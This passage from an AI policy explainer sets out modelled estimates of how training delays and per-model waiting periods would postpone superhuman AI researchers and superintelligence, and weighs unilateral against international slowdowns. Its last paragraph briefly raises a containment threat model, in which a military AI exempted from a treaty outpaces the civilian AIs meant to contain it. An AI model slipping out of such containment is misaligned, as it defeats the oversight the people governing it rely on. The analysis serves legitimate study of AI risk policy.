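In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated the effects with the AI Futures Project's model. The estimates for waiting periods assume that these periods stay in force throughout the takeoff.

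| Measure | Median delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Median delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The company continues its other research during the delay, so it loses far less than six weeks of progress.

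A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to each new AI model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

Two or three extra days make no practical difference to someone fitting air filters or replacing medical equipment, but four extra months could allow a hospital to install several rounds of software updates. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown. Because that is far longer than the American lead over China, he thinks it would probably require an international agreement.

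The effect of a slowdown also depends on who slows down. If only the leader does, its rivals catch up. This makes the world more crowded but gives defenders little extra time, because the rivals soon build equally dangerous systems. If every developer slows down equally, defenders get more time, and a one-month lead gives a smaller advantage in capability. Buterin supports a slowdown through a treaty on the most advanced hardware, but warns that military projects would seek exemptions. A treaty that granted these exemptions could leave a military AI far ahead of the civilian AIs that were supposed to help contain it.
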